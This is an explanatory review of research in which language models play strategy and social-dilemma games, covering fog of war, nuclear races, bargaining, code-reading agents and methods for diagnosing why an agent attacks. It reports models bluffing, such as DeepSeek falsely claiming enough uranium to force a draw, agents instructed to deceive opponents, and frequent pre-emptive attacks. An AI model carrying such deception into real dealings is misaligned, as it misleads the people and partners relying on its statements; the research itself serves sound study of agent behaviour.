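Theories of war and cooperation predict what careful players would do when they can't see everything. Researchers have begun to test what language models do in such games. One of these games combines fog of war, secret weapons and free negotiation.

### A nuclear race under fog

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) sets pairs of language models against each other on a 13-by-7 grid. Each player has a base and tries to destroy the other's, and a mountain barrier with a few passages divides the map. A player sees only what is in range of its own units and buildings. The game keeps a record of the enemy buildings and resource deposits a player has seen, and the turn each was last seen, but the player never learns how much uranium the rival has.

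A player can win by hitting the enemy base twice with tanks or by launching a nuclear bomb. A launch requires a finished missile silo and 25 uranium, and the player must have found the enemy base. Each turn, a player takes up to three actions and can send a short message. It can also propose a ceasefire or a peace that ends the match as a draw, or issue an ultimatum demanding surrender. A win scores 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat 0, but a player who accepts an ultimatum gets 0.5.

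The models kept no memory of their own between turns. Each turn they received their current view, the results of their last turn and the recent diplomatic record. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches:

| Outcome | All 54 matches | The 36 matches under the later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear win | 46 (85%) | 28 (78%) |
| Win with tanks | 4 | 4 |
| Accepted ultimatum | 3 | 3 |
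| Peace | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual destruction | 0 | 0 |

Wins with tanks took 12.3 turns on average, compared with 18.9 for nuclear wins, so the models may have neglected a faster way to win, though four wins are too few to be sure.

### Why no match ended in mutual destruction

If both players launch on the same turn, both lose. In all 46 nuclear matches, only the winner launched, mostly because of the rules rather than restraint by the losers. A launch is secret and takes effect at the end of the turn, so the victim has no chance to respond. Both players would launch together only if they happened to be ready on the same turn.

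The scoring also gives a player who is ready to launch no reason to wait. If the rival launches this turn, the player scores 0 whether it launches or not, so mutual destruction is no worse than an ordinary defeat and can't deter the player from launching. If the rival doesn't launch, launching wins 3 points.

Ricci withdrew an earlier description of this result as a failure of deterrence, but still finds it notable that no losing model, even one with a silo, launched pre-emptively. This isn't much evidence of caution, because any losing model that had met all the conditions for a launch could have won by launching first. The losers either weren't ready to launch or missed a chance to win.

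The newest version of the game warns a player of an enemy launch if the player can see the enemy's silo at the time. Only two matches used this version, and the warning never appeared. Ricci proposes testing whether the warning would lead to retaliation. A player who retaliated would still score 0, but if rivals expected retaliation, launching would become risky and deterrence could begin to work.

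### One peace in fourteen offers

The players exchanged 1,804 messages but accepted very few formal offers:

| Offer | Made | Accepted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | 46 | 3 | No attacks for three turns, but a launch is still possible for 6 extra uranium |
| Ultimatum | 59 | 3 | The player who accepts loses but scores 0.5 |
| Peace | 14 | 1 | The match ends at once, with 1 point each |

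Distrust does not explain all these refusals. War is the wasteful outcome in Fearon's bargaining model, but in *Age of LLM* peace is wasteful, because a draw is worth only 2 points in total and a match with a winner is worth 3. A player gains from a draw only if its chance of winning is below one in three. Two players who agree about the odds can't both be below that threshold unless mutual destruction is quite likely. A ceasefire mainly helps the player closer to the bomb, because it protects that player's silo from tanks.

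The only peace agreement came on turn 16 of a match between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. DeepSeek had a working silo and 24 uranium, one short of what it needed. It sent GLM 5.2 the message "I have 25 uranium now and my silo is operational", and offered a draw as the alternative to defeat. GLM 5.2, which had only 11 uranium, believed the threat and accepted.

DeepSeek's claim was false by only one unit, and DeepSeek could probably have launched a turn later, so GLM 5.2 did well to believe the claim. DeepSeek settled for 1 point when it was close to winning 3. It couldn't see that its opponent was 14 uranium short, so the fog may have helped bring about this peace by hiding how weak GLM 5.2 was.

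### Bluffs, illegal moves and missing controls

Threats in *Age of LLM* revealed almost nothing about who was ahead. In the last four turns of matches that ended in a nuclear or tank win, 28% of the losers' messages contained a threat or a boast, compared with 27% of the winners'. Players mentioned anything nuclear in only 14% of the turns in which they built a nuclear silo, but announced new tanks in 41% of the turns in which they built tanks. They may have been hiding the silos or just not mentioning them, since messages were optional. Ricci identified these messages by keywords, which can miss indirect wording.

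The game rejected 295 of the models' 5,258 actions as illegal. Ricci traces about 58% of these to fog or to losing track of the board:

- In 101 cases, the model tried to act on a cell it couldn't see.
- In 55, it gave an order to a unit that didn't exist or wasn't its own.
- In 14, it attacked a cell that held no valid target.

Ricci therefore treats the rate of illegal actions as a measure of how well a model keeps track of a hidden board. The rate is a rough measure of what a model believes about its rival, because an illegal action can also come from a mistake about the model's own units. For example, a model may move its scout and then try to build on a cell that only the scout could see. Only the 14 attacks clearly concern enemy positions. The count also leaves out wrong beliefs that lead to legal moves, such as defending the wrong side of the base.

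The experiment has other weaknesses. The rules changed over seven versions of the game, and in the first 18 matches, all of which ended in nuclear wins, a base could survive three tank hits instead of one. The prompt included advice to scout early with a drone and to push tanks into enemy territory. Each model played 3 to 15 matches against a different mix of opponents, and Ricci didn't systematically replay pairings with the sides swapped.

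Ricci ran no matches without fog, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on how hidden information affects play. The models might have raced for the bomb and refused peace just as often if they had seen the whole board.

### War when nobody's strength is hidden

Language models also attack when no armies are hidden. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had them play a game in which each player repeatedly chooses to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting, so the worst outcome is being attacked while doing nothing.

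Both players know this ranking, and neither has a secret strength or goal. Each player also knows that the other has been peaceful so far, because otherwise the game would be over. Neither can see the other's current choice. Chupilkin leaves games with asymmetric information, in which one side knows more than the other, to future work.

GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of every version, always against copies of themselves:

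| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players, told there are exactly ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players, length unknown, public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Fear of an attack was enough to start many of these wars. GPT-5 explained one first-period attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Knowing the length of the game made war more likely. A player has no reason to hold back in the last period, which removes the reason to hold back in the period before it, and so on back to the first.

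Chupilkin argues that the public messages reduced war through signals and reciprocity. But players couldn't read each other's messages until the second period, and almost all the difference had appeared by then. The share of games with a first-period war fell from 64% to 41%, and reassurance from the other player can't have caused that drop. The models may have started fewer wars because they knew they would exchange messages later, or because the longer instructions suggested cooperation.

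The models also differed greatly. Across all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet had no wars in the basic two-player game, but all of its games with a known length ended in war.

Chupilkin's software also recorded the models' private reasoning. In the basic game, about half of the entries argued for cooperation and 28% for attacking as a precaution. These shares make the models look more peaceful than they were. Peaceful games ran for ten periods and most wars ended after one, so about five in six of these entries must have come from the 28 peaceful games.

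### Players that read each other's code

In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that reads the other player's code before choosing a move. This can make promises credible. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit it, each scores 3. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player scores at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Fearon's rivals, who couldn't commit to keeping a deal, had no such device.

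Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers replaced names that hinted at what the strategies did, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

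In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a player loses 2 points when the rival picks up a coin of that player's colour. Each pair wrote and rewrote its programs ten times. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped.

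The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. The agents' programs used the rival's code most in the first of the ten rounds and much less afterwards, though the agents still adapted to what they had seen of the rival's earlier programs and moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, simple reciprocal strategies like tit-for-tat worked well without using the rival's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. The study has no version with hidden code, so it doesn't measure how much of the cooperation came from agents being able to read each other's code.

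### Experiments that change only the view

A better way to isolate the effect of information is to keep the game the same and change what the players can see. Environments for doing this with learning agents date back to 2017, when Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *sequential social dilemmas*, games in which cooperating means behaving a certain way over many moves. In one, two agents gathered apples and could use a beam to briefly remove each other from the game. They learned to use the beam more when apples were scarce. DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, collected many such games and tested whether trained agents could get along with agents they hadn't trained with.

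Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used two games and gave agents either the full map or a window of 15 by 15 cells. In Clean Up, agents score by eating apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. Some agents were averse to inequality, so they lost reward for being ahead of the others or behind them. These agents didn't know the others' rewards, so they estimated them by working out what they themselves would have earned in the others' place, and added a forecast of how well each agent would do later.

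With the full map, five of these agents each did about a fifth of the cleaning. Cooperation collapsed when each agent saw only a small window of the map. The agents estimated one another's current rewards as accurately as before, but their forecasts went wrong because each window showed a different part of the map. An agent would then react to "a gap that is not there".

Mohamed and colleagues tested this explanation. Removing the forecast partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents that had access to the others' true rewards ended their cooperation. This is unusually good evidence that misperception can break up cooperation without anyone becoming more hostile. The comparison between the two views is harder to interpret, because the researchers also adjusted the agents' settings for the small window and trained them for longer. Agents designed instead to value the others' success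 went on cooperating.

Seeing more of their rivals' situation can also lead AI players to fight more. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which language models build industry and armies while trying not to exhaust a shared biosphere. The models attacked more often when they could see their neighbours' resources, yet more of the biosphere survived and more players coexisted.

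The combat rules may explain why attacks rose. The larger army always wins, so a player with five military units who sees a neighbour with three knows that an attack will succeed. The attacker would have two units left and could take up to two units of industry. In Fearon's model, visible strength helps the sides agree on a deal, but the players here apparently had no binding deals to make, so it helped them choose targets instead.

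Information about behaviour had a different effect from information about strength. In *NetworkGames* (2025), language models with assigned personalities played social dilemmas with their neighbours in a network. Removing information about how the neighbourhood was behaving reduced cooperation from about 45% to 25%, while removing the record of a pair's own earlier games made little difference.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compares markets in which each agent sees every other agent's action with markets in which it sees only the total. In one game, each agent decides how much to buy, and the price rises with the total. If two agents who value the good at 15 think only of themselves, each buys 5 and gains 25. Each would gain about 28 if both bought 3.75 instead. Agents based on Gemini Pro reached this cooperative level within five rounds.

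Larger groups also cooperated when every action was visible, but not when the agents saw only totals. Yao and colleagues call this irrational, because the total contains everything that affects an agent's payoff. But the total doesn't show who broke a tacit agreement. If it is one unit too high, one agent may have cheated or several may have gone slightly over, so the agents can't tell whom to punish. The agents that saw only totals also didn't know how many others there were, so the comparison changed two things at once. Yao and colleagues report no figures for this comparison. Their printed example of a cooperative prompt explains the benefits of cooperating and how to punish a cheat.

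When players already share a goal, seeing more may mostly save time. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), simulated robots and humans worked together on tasks, and a full view eliminated almost all searching but improved accuracy only slightly.

None of these studies used a game of war over territory, and nobody seems to have published a study in which language models played such a game on the same maps with and without fog. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey by Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), lists modelling what each agent knows under partial observability as one of the field's open problems.

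### Telling misperception from hostility

An action that looks hostile may not be the one the player chose. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Be Careful Who You Trust* with groups of language models playing a stag hunt. In the main setting, the hunt succeeded if at least three of the five players chose the stag. Players who chose the stag scored 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while those who chose the hare always scored 2. The researchers secretly reversed some players' choices, both in the public record and in the game, and had the model write a new justification to match.

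When Liu and colleagues reversed the choice of one player in five, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds. When they reversed four in five, it succeeded in only 12%, although enough players had originally chosen the stag for it to succeed in 78%. Someone who saw only the public record would conclude that most of the group had become selfish. Players who saw fewer others choose the stag in this record were less likely to choose it themselves, but most of the collapse came directly from the reversals. The five-player games had no version without reversals, and the researchers always changed the record and the real action together, so the effect of false reports alone remains unknown.

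Ordinary software can cause the same confusion. In an experiment described in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program records a defection if it can't parse a player's reply and a second attempt also fails. Researchers should therefore check that a player ordered an attack before interpreting it.

Suppose the order was real. Red and Blue are at peace when four of Blue's tanks come out of the fog and head for Red's border, and Red destroys them. The tanks were on their way to stop the army of a third player, Green. Red may have attacked for any of these reasons:

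- *Misperception.* Red hadn't seen Green's army and thought Blue was invading.
- *Hostility.* Red wanted Blue's land and noticed that the tanks were far from help.
- *Well-informed fear.* Red knew where the tanks were going but expected Blue to turn on it after defeating Green.

Researchers can use a log of what Red could see to help determine why it attacked. If Green's army was visible and included in the text that Red received, the fog didn't cause the attack, though Red may still have overlooked the army.

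The researcher can also ask Red, before it moves, how likely Blue is to attack. Asking might change Red's decision, so it is safer to ask a copy of the model with the same input and let the original keep playing. The answer isn't conclusive. Chupilkin warns that a model's written reasoning isn't a direct view of its mental state, and Sobotka and colleagues found that models often fail to act on their beliefs.

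The strongest test is to run the same turn again with the missing fact added. Language models choose partly at random, so this takes many runs. If $x$ is the input Red received and $x^{+}$ is the same input with Green's army added, the effect of the missing fact is

$$\Delta = P(\text{attack} \mid x) - P(\text{attack} \mid x^{+})$$

In a further set of runs, the rules could prevent Blue from ever attacking Red, while leaving Red free to attack. With invented numbers, the results of 100 runs each might look like this:

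| Explanation | Red's estimate that Blue is about to attack | Attacks with the original input | Attacks after adding Green's army | Attacks if Blue can't attack Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | 80% | 70 | 10 | 5 |
| Hostility | 10% | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Well-informed fear | 10% now, 80% later | 70 | 70 | 10 |

Without the last column, a researcher might mistake fear for hostility, because correcting Red's view changes neither. A hostile Red may even attack slightly more often once it learns that Blue will soon be busy with Green.

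The correction should add only the fact in question. Revealing the whole map would also show Red any undefended Blue cities, which could give it a new reason to attack. A control run should add an irrelevant fact of the same length, since any change to the input can affect a model's choice.

*Age of LLM* would be a good place to try this. Its public replays record which cells each player could see, and the models relied entirely on the input they got each turn. A researcher could rebuild that input for most turns and ask the same model to choose again, if its provider still offered it.

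Playing the same maps with and without fog can show how much fog changes the overall amount of fighting. It can't explain a particular attack, because the two games soon develop differently. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 50% to 40%, a researcher would need nearly 400 matches under each condition. At the prices Ricci paid, both sets of matches would cost about $3,000, even with the most expensive model on both sides.

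### From games to deployed agents

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner expect language-model agents to manage people's bank accounts, negotiate supply contracts and handle refunds. These agents will often lack information, as players in the games do. Suppose one company's purchasing agent deals with another company's sales agent, and a delivery doesn't arrive. The purchasing agent can't see the supplier's stock or costs, and each company logs only its own side of the exchange. A storm may have closed the port, but the purchasing agent will know this only if it checks, and the agents in CivBench often didn't check. If it cancels the contract, it may be making the same mistake as Red.

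The methods for investigating Red's attack would also work here. The company could check what information its agent had received before cancelling, then rerun the decision with the news about the port.

Other features of the games don't carry over so easily. *Age of LLM* has fixed rules, while companies can renegotiate a contract, call in a person or go to court. Its players know what a win, a draw and a defeat are worth to both sides, but a purchasing agent may not know how much its own company values a good relationship with the supplier, let alone what the supplier wants. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that real agents, unlike theirs, will rarely be able to read each other's complete code.

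The prompts also differ. Ricci told each model to destroy the enemy base and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw, whereas a company could tell its agent to keep a supplier for ten years. Such instructions can change the outcome even when the game stays the same. When Yao and colleagues told their agents to maximise only the current round's profit, the agents settled into the selfish equilibrium, but they cooperated when given advice on how to do so. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* proposes checking for this problem by varying the players' personas, the wording of the instructions and the format of the players' memory while keeping a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed.

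How often models attacked, bluffed or refused peace is therefore a poor predictor of what deployed agents will do. Results that follow from what each player knows are more likely to hold elsewhere. Whatever goals their prompts contain, purchasing agents, like players with silos, can't retaliate in time against an action that stays secret until it takes effect, or tell from a total alone which of several partners broke an agreement.
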